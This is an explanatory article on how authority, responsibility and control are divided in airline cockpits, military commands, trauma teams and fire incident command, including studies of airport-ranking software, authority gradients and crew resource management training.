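# How humans and automated systems share decision authority in crews and command structures

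## Authority, responsibility and control in a crew

A crew is a group of people who carry out one operation together, each doing part of the work. Examples include the two pilots of an airliner and the dispatcher who follows their flight from the ground, the doctors and nurses around a trauma patient, the watch on a ship's bridge, and the staff of a military headquarters. Every crew has to settle who may make which decisions. Many crews now have to settle this for automated systems too, because these systems do part of the work, and some of them recommend what to do next or act before a person has chosen to. Researchers in aviation, medicine, military studies and computer science have written about this, often using the same terms in different senses.

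### Command and its elements

A role is the set of tasks a person has during one job, while a rank is a standing position that the person keeps from job to job. Airlines separate the two in the cockpit. Captain and first officer are ranks, while pilot flying and pilot monitoring are roles. The pilots commonly swap roles from one flight to the next, so on many flights the first officer flies the aircraft while the captain monitors.

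Military doctrine is a good place to start with the remaining terms, because armed forces have had to write down their definitions. The Australian Defence Force's *Command* (2024), a text for training officers, defines command as the authority that a commander lawfully exercises over subordinates "by virtue of rank or assignment". Assignment also gives people command outside the military. An airline captain commands a particular flight because the airline assigned them to it, and has no authority over the crew of another aircraft.

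On this account, command has five elements: responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership. Responsibility is the duty to bring about or prevent an outcome. Authority is the right and power to judge, act or command. The kind that matters most in a crew is command authority, the recognised right to make the crew's decisions and have the others carry them out. Accountability means being the one who must answer for the outcome afterwards. Under the Australian standard, commanders must answer for what happens on their watch, whatever they personally knew or did. The doctrine's model is the American general in command of US forces across a whole region who told the Senate in 2017 that he accepted responsibility for a failed raid in Yemen.

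Leadership is influence over people, and it needs no legal authority. A doctor who happens to be on board can lead the care of a sick passenger without commanding anyone. Control is narrower than command. In doctrine, it is authority over part of what subordinates do, and it concerns implementing orders. For pilots and engineers, the person or device in control is simply the one whose inputs move the machine.

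Authority, responsibility and control do not always belong to the same person. A commander can delegate authority to a subordinate but stays accountable for the mission and for the people on it. Similarly, for charter flights and other "supplemental" operations, the US Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibility for operational control* lets an airline's director of operations delegate the functions of continuing or diverting a flight, but not the responsibility for them. The Australian Defence Force nonetheless treats authority and accountability as preconditions of responsibility, and finds it "difficult to see how responsibility can exist" without them. That is a sensible standard for designing a command, but it is too simple to describe how crews work in practice.

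### The rights within one decision

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes styles of military command as ways of distributing decision rights. A centralised force gives those rights to one person or a few, while a decentralised force spreads them more widely, as in mission command, where a superior states the purpose and leaves the method to subordinates. Most forces mix the two.

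A single decision divides in much the same way. Someone frames the options by settling what the choices are and what counts for or against each. Someone proposes an option, someone decides, and someone executes the decision. Crew members may also monitor how it is going, object if they think it is wrong, or take over the task. A lone pilot in a small aircraft holds nearly all of these rights, while in a crew they are spread across several people.

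Consider an airliner over the sea with a passenger who has chest pain. The crew can continue to the destination or divert, which means landing somewhere else. Such cases are fairly common. Alves, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *In-Flight Medical Events on Commercial Airline Flights*, counted 77,790 medical events on 84 airlines in 2022 and 2023, about one for every 212 flights, all of them serious enough for the crew to call a doctor on the ground. Only 1.7% ended in a diversion. On a US airline the rights fall roughly like this, first in an all-human crew and then in one with software that ranks the nearby airports:

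| Right | Captain, first officer and dispatcher | The same crew with ranking software |
|---|---|---|
| Frame the options | All three, from charts, weather, fuel and the airline's preferences | Largely the people who chose the software's criteria, though pilots may be able to edit them |
| Propose | Any of the three, and doctors on board or on the ground | The software as well, often before anyone has spoken |
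| Decide | Captain | Captain |
| Execute | Pilot flying, who may be the first officer; the dispatcher amends the flight plan | As before |
| Monitor | Pilot monitoring and dispatcher | As before, with software that rescores the airports as conditions change |
| Object | First officer by speaking up; dispatcher with some legal force | As before; the software can mark a choice in red but cannot hold it up |
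| Take over | First officer if the captain cannot act; dispatcher if contact fails | As before |

Authority, the right to decide, is clearer than responsibility or control. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* makes the pilot in command, who on an airliner is the captain, directly responsible for the aircraft and "the final authority" on its operation. SKYbrary's *Medical Emergencies*, a guide for flight crews, describes the same arrangement when a passenger falls ill. Cabin crew report the symptoms, the pilots relay them to a medical service on the ground for advice, and the captain decides. MedAire, a company that provides such a service, agrees that the pilot "has the final say".

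The Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibility for operational control* (2014) makes the captain and dispatcher jointly responsible for planning and releasing a flight before departure. Both must sign the release, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibility for dispatch release* allows them to sign only if both believe the flight can be made safely, so either can veto it. Once the aircraft is in the air, the dispatcher must still monitor it, pass on safety information, and cancel or redispatch the flight if either the captain or the dispatcher thinks it cannot safely continue.

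According to lawyers at the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2010), that last duty gives the dispatcher less say in decisions than a quick reading suggests. A dispatcher who learns of an emergency must notify the captain, find out what the captain has decided and record it. The dispatcher may not declare an emergency against the captain's judgement, and may act alone only when communication with the pilot is impossible or has broken down.

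The dispatcher's objection does have legal force. Under another section of the Code of Federal Regulations, a captain may not let a flight continue towards an airport if either the captain or the dispatcher thinks it cannot get there safely, unless the captain sees no safer procedure. The dispatcher therefore comes close to having responsibility for a flight's safety without the power to impose a decision on it, a combination that is hard to conceive of under the Australian doctrine. The rule does not mention the first officer, who sits beside the captain and may well be flying the aircraft.

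People with no authority over the aircraft can still influence what the captain decides. Alves and colleagues found that, after statistical adjustment for other factors, the odds of a diversion were almost eight times higher when a volunteer physician took part. Some of that may reflect how ill the passengers were, since doctors are more likely to get involved when a case looks serious, and adjustment seldom removes such differences completely. But the physicians' advice probably matters too. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Why airlines hope physicians aren't on board during medical emergencies*, clinicians among the passengers recommend diverting more readily than airlines' hired consultants on the ground, and a diversion can cost as much as $200,000.

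Framing can also affect a captain's decision. An FAA circular on operational control passes on a recommendation from US accident investigators that airlines refrain from suggesting continued flight for the sake of the schedule. The investigators evidently thought such suggestions were dangerous, even though they don't change the captain's legal right to decide.

### When software joins the crew

An automated partner is any automated system that performs part of a crew's work. The simplest are autopilots that hold a height and heading by fixed rules. In *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, Shively, Lachter and colleagues describe a progression from these to flight management computers, and then to newer systems that suggest courses of action and monitor the operators. One common way to grade automated systems is a ten-level scale that runs from full human control to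 a machine that acts without consulting anyone.

A system can count as a partner without recommending anything. Hepworth and colleagues, who define artificial intelligence as "the automation of cognition", include systems that only combine sensor data into a single picture for a commander. They point out that such a picture can still influence the decision, so in the terms used here, the system frames the decision.

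In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) put 19 conversational AI models into small teams with a scripted colleague who caused trouble, using tasks drawn partly from aviation accident reports. The leading models passed at least 93% of the tests in which the colleague pressed for an unsafe shortcut, so they can exercise a right to object if a crew gives them one. When the colleague had the deciding fact without realising it, the leading models passed 88% of the tests, but models with openly available weights passed only 30%.

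Software that ranks airports falls somewhere between manual and automated decision-making. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) had 32 airline pilots choose diversion airports in a flight simulator. The software scored each airport by a weighted sum of criteria such as remaining fuel, and a shortfall lowered the score more than a surplus raised it. The researchers tuned the weights by hand, without machine learning, but there were so many criteria that they still found it hard to tell why a given airport ranked first. One group of eight pilots saw recommendations when an emergency began. A second group saw only coloured warnings about each airport, both in normal flight and in the emergency. A third saw the warnings in normal flight and then recommendations, and a fourth saw the same information in a plain table.

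One scenario was a passenger's heart attack between Tenerife and the European mainland. The software ranked Casablanca first. The researchers expected resistance because four pilots they had consulted beforehand preferred Faro in Portugal or a return to Tenerife. But 31 of the 32 pilots in the study chose Casablanca because it was about ten minutes closer. They included seven of the eight with the plain table, so the ranking made no visible difference to the choice.

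Pilots who saw recommendations only in the emergency tended to reach a decision by starting from the top airport and looking for something wrong with it, while those with the plain table tended to go through the first few. Starting from the top airport is harmless when that airport is a good choice, but it would matter if the ranking left out something important. For example, Shively and colleagues note that a pilot may know more than the automation about the hospitals near a particular airport.

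In another scenario, Hamburg airport had closed, and the software recommended Hanover without accounting for the other Hamburg-bound flights that would also divert there. Six of the eight pilots who saw only recommendations chose Hanover without considering the traffic, compared with one of the eight who saw the plain table. The groups were small, so the sixfold difference is uncertain (95% interval 0.92 to 39). Still, the pilots were professionals under no time pressure, and Zhang and colleagues had told them that the software used only what the table displayed. Four of the eight pilots who saw only coloured warnings made the same choice, though the difference between that group and the plain-table group could easily be due to chance. Some of them found the red marks on slightly wet runways at other airports hard to ignore, even though they judged those runways perfectly usable.

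The pilots in every group kept the right to decide, but someone who was not on the aircraft had done much of the framing by choosing the criteria and colours. The pilot in command can legally change during flight, as the pilots' association AOPA explains, but one pilot has to relinquish the position and another has to accept it. The rights to frame and propose shift without any such exchange, including between humans. One captain in the experiment described taking care not to name a favourite airport first, because the first officer would agree and the crew would lose its second opinion.

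Some systems also give advice without being asked. *LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) connected a language model to a flight simulator so that a master warning in the cockpit activates the model. In a fuel-leak scenario, the pilot called up the model and received a prioritised list of diversion airports. In a hydraulic failure on final approach, the model came on automatically and advised continuing the landing. The pilots remain "the final authority", meaning they have the right to prevail when they and the system disagree. Pilots who followed the advice resolved the situation faster, but this evidence is anecdotal because the trial had only three pilots.

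Decision rights in a crew can change with a mode setting while everyone's rank stays the same. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025) describes a simulated search in which a person flies one aircraft and a software partner flies another. In automatic mode, the software sets its own search priorities. In a second mode, the person sets the priorities and the software does the searching. In a third, the person can send the software's aircraft to a chosen point or make it hold.

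Designers have been slower to give machines the right to take over than any other right. Shively and colleagues expect the human pilot to stay in command for the foreseeable future. But they also consider automation that would alert air traffic control or the airline's dispatchers, and in extreme cases take control of the aircraft, if the pilot left the flight plan without a plausible explanation. It might also track the pilot's heart rate, blood pressure and gaze in case the pilot collapses.

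## Rank and speaking up in standing hierarchies

A first officer who disagrees with the captain is free to object but often doesn't. The captain in the diversion experiment who avoided naming a favourite airport first was allowing for this. Pilots and psychologists attribute such silence to the authority gradient, the difference in status and power between crew members. Crew members hesitate to question the person in charge when the gradient is steep, but speak freely when it is shallow.

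### What makes a gradient steep

Rank contributes to the authority gradient but does not determine it. The same captain can have a steep gradient with a nervous newcomer and a shallow one with a colleague of twenty years. Competence and workload are also separate from the gradient. A captain can be a much better pilot than the first officer and still welcome correction, and a first officer who misses an error while busy with the radio is not deferring to the captain. These factors are easy to confuse in practice because observers can't tell from silence alone why someone didn't speak up.

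Albright (2025), a pilot who has flown for the US Air Force and in corporate aviation, illustrates the steep gradient with a story from Pan Am in 1971. A new first officer watched a senior captain descend towards Honolulu without lowering the landing gear. He said nothing at 1,500 feet or at 1,000, and finally asked about it at 600. The captain snapped at him, then ordered the gear down. Three days later the chief pilot told the first officer to keep his mouth shut if he wanted to keep his job, so the airline helped make the gradient steep by punishing him for speaking up. Later that year the same captain flew a cargo aircraft into the ground short of the runway at Guam, killing all four people on board.

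An authority gradient can also run against rank. In 1990 a Northwest Airlines captain, back at work after six years away, flew with a first officer who was still on probation but had exaggerated his experience. The captain came to rely on him, and an accident before takeoff in poor weather killed a crew member and several passengers.

Many texts recommend a flat gradient, but Albright prefers one slightly steeper, in which the captain asks for views when there is time and everyone knows who has the last word. He describes two easy-going pilots who left every decision to each other and ended up in Africa without enough fuel for the next leg, because each assumed the other had arranged it. Albright chose his cases to make a point, and a bad gradient is easy to diagnose after a crash. But the fuel story shows that two people with equal responsibility may each leave a job to the other, a risk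 that advocates of a flat gradient tend to overlook.

### From accidents to crew resource management

According to *Safety behaviours* (2019), a training series from Australia's aviation regulator, CASA, the US Air Force's inspector general recommended teamwork training in 1951 based on 7,518 accidents. Airlines took about thirty years to act on the idea.

A run of disasters in the 1970s changed their minds. Crews were flying sound aircraft into the ground, and as The Psychologist recounts, this kind of accident came to dominate safety thinking. In 1977 two Boeing 747s collided on a runway in Tenerife and 583 people died. *Effects of Flight Crew Role Assignment on Aviation Accidents and Incidents* (Becker and Ayton, 2024) notes that investigators listed a steep authority gradient as a contributing factor, because the captain had suppressed concerns that other crew members raised. After a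 United Airlines crash in 1978, US investigators criticised both the captain, for not accepting input from the crew, and the flight engineer, for not being assertive enough.

A simulator lets researchers compare how different crews handle the same problem, which accident reports cannot do because they cover only the flights that went wrong. In *A simulator study of the interaction of pilot workload with errors, vigilance, and decisions* (1979), Ruffell Smith had airline crews fly a complete trip in a simulated Boeing 747 at two levels of workload. In the harder part, an engine fault forced them to shut the engine down and choose somewhere to land while dealing with other problems.

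The average number of errors rose with workload but did not track the crews' heart rates. Errors also varied greatly between crews, which workload alone could hardly explain because every crew flew the same scenario. Some of the variation was associated with how recently a crew had last flown. NASA was interested in whether the rest depended on how well a crew used the people and information it had.

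NASA held a workshop on the subject the same year. Its researchers attributed most of the human error in air crashes to failures of communication, decision-making and leadership, and the remedy became known as cockpit resource management, a term from the workshop. *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* (Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, 1999) describes the training that followed. United Airlines started the first comprehensive US programme in 1981. It was modelled on a seminar for corporate managers and had pilots diagnose their own management style. Many early courses used games with no connection to flying, such as ranking the supplies needed to survive on the moon, and some pilots called the training "charm school".

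In the mid-1980s cockpit resource management became crew resource management (CRM), and trainers turned from individual personalities to briefings, stress and group decisions. By the early 1990s airlines were extending the courses to cabin crew, dispatchers and mechanics. From 1990 the US regulator let airlines design their own pilot training if they built CRM into technical instruction and simulator sessions, and in 1995 CRM became mandatory for airline pilots worldwide. Trainers then presented it as a way for crews to avoid errors, catch them, and limit the damage from those they don't catch.

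*Whither CRM?* (Pollitt, Vlaskamp and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include serving captains and instructors in crew resource management (CRM), describes the current form of CRM training, which dates from the early 2000s. It teaches crews to anticipate threats such as bad weather as well as manage their own errors. European rules added startle, surprise and resilience to the syllabus in 2015, and examiners now assess teamwork and decision-making alongside technical flying.

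Crew resource management (CRM) has expanded a great deal since it was mainly about domineering captains and timid juniors, and the expansion may have blurred its purpose. When Helmreich and colleagues asked crews what CRM was, a typical answer was training to help people work together better. That is true, but it leaves out the reason for working together better, which is to reduce errors.

### What happens when the captain flies

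In 2003 the US regulator changed its guidance to call the second working role in the cockpit "pilot monitoring" instead of "pilot not flying", to describe what the person should be doing. The pilot flying operates the controls, by hand or through the autopilot. The pilot monitoring watches the flight path, the aircraft's systems and the other pilot. The captain decides who takes each role, and captains fly about half the time.

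The captain stays in command no matter which pilot is flying. A captain who monitors the first officer's flying is therefore checking a junior pilot, but when the captain flies, the first officer has to check the person in command.

Beveridge, Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *Command and Control*, reviewed research on whether crew performance depends on which pilot is flying. They scanned 673 studies and kept 16 reports covering 18 studies, most of them published between 1990 and 2015. Sixteen of the 18 found a significant relationship, and in general crews did worse with the captain at the controls. *Role Playing*, Werfelman's 2018 article for the Flight Safety Foundation, sets out the reviewers' three explanations, each of which would call for a different remedy.

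One explanation is workload. Flying takes attention that the captain also needs for commanding. In the reviewed studies, overloaded captains had more trouble keeping track of the situation and took longer to decide when they were flying. In an earlier analysis of 221 US airline incidents, Jentsch and colleagues (1999) found that the captain was flying in 64% of them. Captains in that sample also made more tactical errors when flying than when monitoring. If workload is the cause, the first officer's boldness and skill should make no difference. Handing over the controls would help, but assertiveness training would do little.

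Differences in expertise also affect how well crew members catch errors. Captains and first officers made errors at similar rates, but captains detected more of them. Inexperienced first officers could misjudge a risk, overlook an option or underestimate how much time they had. Some overloaded themselves trying to look competent and monitored less well as a result. First officers would still have these problems even if they had no fear of the captain, so the remedy is better training in monitoring.

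The remaining explanation is that the first officer notices the error but keeps quiet because of the captain's status. The reviewed studies mention worries about career and sensitivity to a captain's silence or slightly dismissive remarks. One from 1998 found that monitoring pilots were more assertive about an outside threat than about a mistake by the pilot flying. Lack of skill does not obviously explain that difference, although a storm may be easier to spot than a colleague's slip. However, a 2010 study found that captains and first officers were equally unlikely to challenge errors by the pilot monitoring. If status were the only cause, captains should have challenged much more freely. Beveridge and colleagues attribute the result to the workload of flying.

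A more recent experiment comes closer to separating status from expertise. Behrend and Dehais (2020), whose work Becker and Ayton summarise, tested 62 airline pilots on a simulated landing with a tailwind that required them, under company procedures, to abandon the approach. Only about half did so. Captains and first officers did not differ significantly among the pilots who were flying, but among those monitoring, significantly more captains than first officers called off the landing. First officers evidently knew the rule about as well as captains, since those who were flying applied it about as often, so the reluctance of those monitoring looks more like an effect of status than of ignorance. However, the experiment used one scenario and modest groups, and the absence of a significant difference among the pilots who were flying does not prove there was none.

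### Whether a commander should keep hands off the controls

Perhaps captains should let first officers fly and limit themselves to commanding and monitoring. Beveridge and colleagues note that ship captains, control-room supervisors and military commanders seldom operate the controls themselves. Studies of nuclear power stations also found that supervisors needed to step back from active operation to keep an accurate view of what was happening.

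One accident review seems to support the idea, but two others found no effect. In the first, US investigators looked at 37 major accidents from 1978 to 1990 in which the crew's actions played a part. The captain had been flying in 30 of them, but the investigators declined to draw any conclusion from this. The other two reviews were small: one covered 50 accidents, and the other could establish who was flying in only 24 of its 156.

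Becker and Ayton carried out the largest test so far. They took airline accidents and incidents from 2000 to 2020 and excluded those that had purely technical causes, involved more than one aircraft or happened while taxiing. Records showed who was flying in 841 of the remaining 2,293 events. The captain was flying in 71% of those 841 and the first officer in 29%. The captain was flying in 80% of the accidents that destroyed the aircraft or damaged it beyond repair.

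These figures are meaningful only if captains fly about half of all flights. To check, Becker and Ayton looked at collisions with birds and other wildlife, which presumably happen regardless of who is flying. They could identify the pilot flying in 30 cases, and it was the captain in 14. The sample is small, but if captains flew 71% of the time, a count of 14 or fewer out of 30 would occur in less than one in a hundred samples.

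It does not settle whether captains fly more of the difficult flights. Captains choose who flies, and some authorities and airlines also require the captain to fly in very poor visibility or at difficult airports such as Aspen and Funchal. Becker and Ayton regard such requirements as rare, and they may well be right. But a captain who sees a stormy forecast can choose to fly that leg without any rule requiring it. Bird strikes happen on easy flights as well as hard ones. Suppose captains fly half of all flights and two-thirds of the dangerous ones. They would then be at the controls in most accidents even if they flew as safely as first officers. An airline could investigate this using its records of who flew each leg and in what weather.

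Captains also take over when things are already going wrong. In 110 of the 841 events, the pilots either swapped control or both worked the controls at once, and Becker and Ayton coded 107 of these as the captain flying. As an extreme check, they counted all 107 as the first officer flying instead, and the captain's share fell from 71% to 58%. The difference between captains and first officers was still statistically significant, but much smaller.

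If status or expertise explained the pattern, poor teamwork should be more common when the captain is flying. It was not more common across all the events where Becker and Ayton could judge both teamwork and who was flying. It was more common in the accidents that destroyed the aircraft, where the captain was flying in 82% of those with a teamwork problem and 57% of those without one. Only 21 of these accidents had no teamwork problem, so the comparison is weak evidence.

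Becker and Ayton conclude that the industry is "fatally wrong" to assume that captains can safely command and fly at the same time, which is a stronger claim than their data support. The simulator studies and accident counts together make it likely that crews are somewhat more at risk when the captain flies. Nobody knows how much more, and the accident counts alone probably exaggerate the increase.

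Under a blanket rule, captains would never fly and would lose their skill, as Becker and Ayton acknowledge. Another objection is that first officers may be too inexperienced to do all the flying. PsyPost reports that Beveridge replied by asking why airlines then consider the same first officers capable of supervising someone else's flying, which arguably takes better judgement. The question is fair, but it equally supports training first officers more thoroughly before they do either job.

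Some arrangements stop short of a blanket rule. One major European airline had the first officer fly from the start of the descent until the point where the crew must decide whether to land, so that the captain could monitor. Becker and Ayton go further and suggest qualifying both pilots as captains, so that command could alternate between flights and always go to the pilot who is monitoring. This would relieve the commander of flying while keeping both pilots in practice, though they want careful research first. Beveridge and colleagues more modestly ask for guidance on when and how a captain should hand over the controls.

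At present, captains usually take the controls from first officers rather than hand them over. Of the 55 announced changes of control in Becker and Ayton's sample, captains took over in 52 and gave the controls away in three. The sample includes only flights that ended in an accident or incident, so it leaves out every case in which a captain took over and nothing went wrong.

A commander who takes over without announcing it can do particular harm. In 2001 the American submarine USS Greeneville surfaced underneath the Ehime Maru, a Japanese training vessel, and nine people died. The submarine's commanding officer had started directing the steering himself without acknowledging it. He was also behind schedule and rushing the crew, and according to CASA, his style and comments discouraged them from backing him up. The case therefore fits the workload and status explanations equally well.

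### Hierarchy on mountains and in other teams

Researchers who study accidents are likely to see the harm a steep hierarchy does and miss its benefits, because nobody investigates the flights on which prompt obedience saved time. Anicich, Swaab and Galinsky (2015) examined both successes and deaths, using records of 30,625 climbers from 56 countries on 5,104 Himalayan expeditions. Expeditions from countries whose cultures endorse hierarchy more strongly got more climbers to the summit, but also had more climbers die on the way.

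The pattern appeared in group expeditions but not among solo climbers, so it probably reflects how people behave in groups rather than national differences in fitness or daring. Experienced climbers also told the researchers they would expect a hierarchical team to coordinate better but share less information. However, the study measured each country's values, and a leader from a hierarchical country may run an easy-going expedition.

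Greer and colleagues (2018) combined 54 studies of 13,914 teams. Hierarchy had a correlation of −0.08 with team performance and −0.11 with viability, a team's capacity to go on working together. Both effects are harmful but very small, and the first accounts for less than 1% of the variation in performance between teams. Hierarchy did harm by increasing conflict, and the harm was worse in teams whose membership kept changing, whose members had different skills, or whose ranking was open to change. Hierarchy did not generally improve coordination, the benefit its defenders expect, although it did more good when the task was ambiguous.

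An average like this is weak evidence about whether a cockpit should have a captain. The law requires one, and the ranks do not change during a flight, but airlines can change how the captain uses the position. The Himalayan results suggest that this is hard to do well because the deference that makes a team quick to follow a plan can also keep its members quiet when the plan is bad.

Helmreich and colleagues report that CRM courses designed in the United States often worked poorly in other countries. Telling junior pilots to question the captain had little effect where questioning a superior is considered disrespectful. Pilots from such countries were also less willing to disengage the automation, so deference to captains and deference to machines may be related.

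### Whether training changes what crews do

Helmreich and colleagues argue that accident rates cannot be used to test whether CRM training works, because accidents are too rare and courses too varied to isolate the training's effect. Incident reports are no better, since reporting is voluntary and nobody knows how many incidents go unreported. Good performance in a simulator examination shows only that pilots can cooperate when an examiner is watching and their licences are at stake.

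Helmreich and colleagues put most trust in observations made on ordinary flights, with no consequences for the crew. These showed that CRM training changed behaviour as intended when it included simulator practice and regular refreshers. Pilots' attitudes also improved. But when the researchers surveyed pilots again several years later, acceptance of the basic ideas had declined, even among those who had taken refresher courses. A few pilots at every airline rejected the whole approach, and remedial training had little effect on them.

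The evidence has not improved much since. Pollitt and colleagues cite two large reviews, covering aviation and other industries, in which trainees liked CRM training and reported better attitudes and behaviour, but neither review could establish whether the training made organisations safer. Pollitt and colleagues also think that many airlines now deliver it badly, through lectures or online modules taken alone, which give people no practice in talking to each other. A disappointing result from such a course would be weak evidence about what good CRM training can do.

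Becker and Ayton are more pessimistic. The proportion of events with the captain flying rose between 2000 and 2020, after CRM had become compulsory and the monitoring role had its new name, and they conclude that neither reform solved the problem. But that proportion does not measure how often accidents happen, and the fatal accident rate fell from a little under one per million flights in 1990 to less than half that from 2000 onwards. CRM could have made flying safer whichever pilot was flying but helped more when it was the first officer, which would have raised the captain's share of the remaining accidents. The fall in the accident rate does not show that CRM worked either, because better aircraft and warning systems could equally explain it.

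Their finding that poor teamwork contributed to 730 of the 834 events they could judge has a similar weakness. Ordinary flights may contain many of the same lapses, so without a comparison to those flights, nobody can tell how much the lapses raise the risk.

It is clearer that many first officers still hesitate to speak up. Pollitt and colleagues report that Perkins and colleagues found first officers hold back when a flight deck lacks psychological safety, the shared belief that people can take interpersonal risks such as disagreeing. Perkins and colleagues argue that CRM does not give captains adequate tools for creating it. The early courses urged juniors to be assertive, but when the Pan Am first officer eventually spoke up, his chief pilot taught him not to do it again. Perkins and colleagues' argument puts more of the burden on the captain, which seems right because the captain has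 far more influence over what happens to someone who speaks up.

Some trainers now teach pilots to take over the controls as well as speak up. In 2022 the US regulator issued non-binding guidance that pilots of every rank should practise taking over when monitoring, and responding properly when the other pilot takes over from them. European rules require training in taking over only for captains who instruct others, so a first officer there may never have practised what to do after a captain ignores two warnings.

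## Leadership in crews assembled for one task

An ad hoc crew is assembled for one task, from people who may not have worked together before, and disbands when the task is over. It has no time to find out who is good at what or who takes correction badly, and it may face its hardest decisions in the first few minutes. McKinney, Barker and colleagues use the term "swift starting action teams" for groups of highly trained strangers from one organisation. In their view, whether such a team performs well immediately depends on how its members communicate and on the values they share about communication.

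Strangers can work together this quickly because they already know each other's jobs. A surgeon working with an unfamiliar nurse still knows roughly what the nurse will do next, what the nurse may do without asking, and whose orders the nurse will follow, so they have much less to negotiate. The crew still has to know who is leading, and in a trauma team the leader can change several times during one patient's treatment.

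### Three leaders and one patient

In *Dynamic Delegation*, Klein, Ziegert and colleagues (2006) studied the resuscitation unit of an American trauma centre that admits more than 7,000 patients a year. They gave the centre a pseudonym, but Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, identifies it as the Shock Trauma Center in Baltimore. The unit stabilises people with injuries such as gunshot wounds before they go to surgery, a ward or home.

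Each patient gets a team with three leadership posts. The attending surgeon is the most experienced. The fellow has finished specialist training and is spending an extra year at the centre. The admitting resident is still in specialist training and is the doctor assigned to that patient. Other residents, an anaesthetist, a nurse and a technician complete the team. The team usually lasts between 15 minutes and an hour, and the next patient may get a different one because shifts start and end at different times. Residents leave the unit after a month or two.

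In the first phase, the researchers interviewed ten staff members and spent more than 150 hours watching the treatment of about 100 patients. They asked broad questions, such as who the leader was. In the second phase, they interviewed 23 more people and watched the treatment of about 75 patients over another 100 hours. They presented their tentative conclusions to these interviewees and asked whether they were correct. About 40% accepted the conclusions as they stood, and the others thought them quite accurate but suggested changes.

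People tend to agree when they are shown a theory and asked if it is right. All 23 people asked were attending surgeons, fellows or residents, the groups that fill the three leadership posts. Nurses and anaesthetists took part in the first phase but had no formal chance to correct the conclusions.

When asked who the leader was, most respondents said there were three. Others identified two, or only one, though not always the same one. Respondents talked about what "the attending" or "the fellow" does and rarely mentioned anyone by name. Klein and colleagues concluded that leadership belonged to the three posts, whoever filled them that day.

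Only one of the three is supposed to lead at a time. The active leader sets the overall plan, decides which injury to treat first and changes course when new information arrives. The leader need not be the most senior person present. The researchers often saw one doctor directing the team while a more experienced one stood a few feet back and said nothing. Staff thought it was very important for someone to be clearly in the lead. One fellow said that when a patient is dying and nobody is leading, things go badly and everyone looks around for someone to speak, but the work improves as soon as one person does.

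An attending can take over the lead from a fellow or a resident at any moment, and a fellow can take over from a resident. Nobody can take over from a person above them, but they can still object. Nurses rank below residents, yet many know the work better, and an attending described them telling residents to stop making mistakes, or fetching the attending if necessary. The authority gradient is therefore steep, but the unit has a recognised way to deal with a junior doctor who is making mistakes.

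In one case, the lead passed from the fellow to the attending physician and back within minutes. A car-crash victim arrived by helicopter and the team began work. The attending arrived a few minutes later, sat down about eight feet from the bed and wrote notes. When the patient moaned, the attending got up, questioned the fellow, ordered some tests and procedures, and went back to the chair.

Senior doctors take the lead back mainly when a patient's condition is urgent or unfamiliar. They hand it over more readily when they trust the junior doctor and when they are confident they can fix the junior's mistakes. One attending said that residents could try only procedures the attending could do better. A fellow described giving residents "enough rope to hang themselves but not enough to hang the patient". Temperament also matters, since some attendings like to do everything themselves and others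 prefer to stand back. Over weeks, attendings give a good fellow more independence and check in only briefly.

### How dynamic delegation differs from similar arrangements

Klein and colleagues use the term dynamic delegation for this pattern, in which senior leaders rapidly and repeatedly hand the active lead to junior leaders and take it back. In ordinary delegation, which is slower and narrower, a manager gives a subordinate a defined task and the authority to carry it out, and at least one leadership textbook warns against taking the task back. In the trauma unit, the attending hands over direction of the whole team and may take it back a minute later without anyone taking offense.

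It also differs from shared leadership as most researchers use the term, where team members influence each other informally and several may lead at once. In the trauma unit, only people in three positions can lead, and the ranking of those positions never changes. A doctor in the unit objected to anything looser, saying, "You don't take a vote on what to do with the patient."

The National Research Council's *Human Elements of Team Decision Making* (2014) recommends rotating team members through different jobs so that they understand each other's work and can stand in for each other, and suggests that the leader's job can sometimes rotate too. A leader who rotates out gives up the post until the next turn, whereas an attending physician who hands over the lead keeps the post and the right to step back in. The attending can therefore risk giving the lead to someone inexperienced.

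Dynamic delegation is most easily confused with an absence of leadership. An attending physician who sits silently may be watching closely or may have stopped paying attention, and the team at the bedside may be unable to tell which until something goes wrong and the attending either steps in or doesn't.

According to Klein and colleagues, the practice depends on three conditions: the unit cares about training juniors, it cares about reliable treatment, and its members accept a ranking by expertise. The first gives seniors a reason to hand over the lead, the second gives them a reason to take it back, and the third lets them do both. This suggests that the practice would be much less common in a hospital with no trainees, however good its teamwork.

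### Building a command structure at a fire

A large fire poses the same problem with many more people. The usual American solution is the incident command system, which Firehouse's *Introduction to Incident Management System* traces to wildland firefighting. The system grew out of California fires in the 1970s at which crews could not identify a leader or chain of command, and city fire services adopted it in the 1980s.

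The system is a standard set of posts that a commander fills as needed. The first officer to arrive takes command and does every job until there is someone else to do it. As the fire grows, the commander creates posts for operations, planning, logistics and finance, each with its own head, and more posts below them. A kitchen fire may need none of these. When the work shrinks, the commander closes posts and sends people home or moves them elsewhere. Firefighters from different stations can fit in quickly because they have all learned the same posts.

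Bigley and Roberts (2001) studied a fire department that used the incident command system, and Klein and colleagues compare the results with their own. In both studies, strict structure and quick adaptation supported each other. Fire commanders switched people between established posts as the emergency changed and let experienced subordinates improvise within limits. Authority also moved to people who knew more about a problem than their superiors did, which Bigley and Roberts call "authority migrating".

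Under the trauma centre's rules, authority could not move upwards like this, probably because rank there follows surgical experience fairly closely, so the person with the right to take over usually knows the most. One fellow did remark that some residents had more years of experience than the fellows. But at a chemical fire, the only person who understands the chemical might be a junior firefighter.

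Handovers also differ. Noggin, which sells emergency-management software, sets out the rule that command may pass only with a briefing on everything the next commander needs to continue safely. In the trauma bay, a fellow can take the lead by stepping up to the bed and speaking more firmly. That works when everyone is looking at the same patient. A commander arriving at a warehouse fire can't see the crews inside, so watching the outgoing commander would not be enough.

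Large incidents may have a team of officers at the command post. Fire Engineering, a trade magazine, says that the team is not management by committee, and that officers may not use it to hand off parts of the commander's responsibility without accountability for the decisions.

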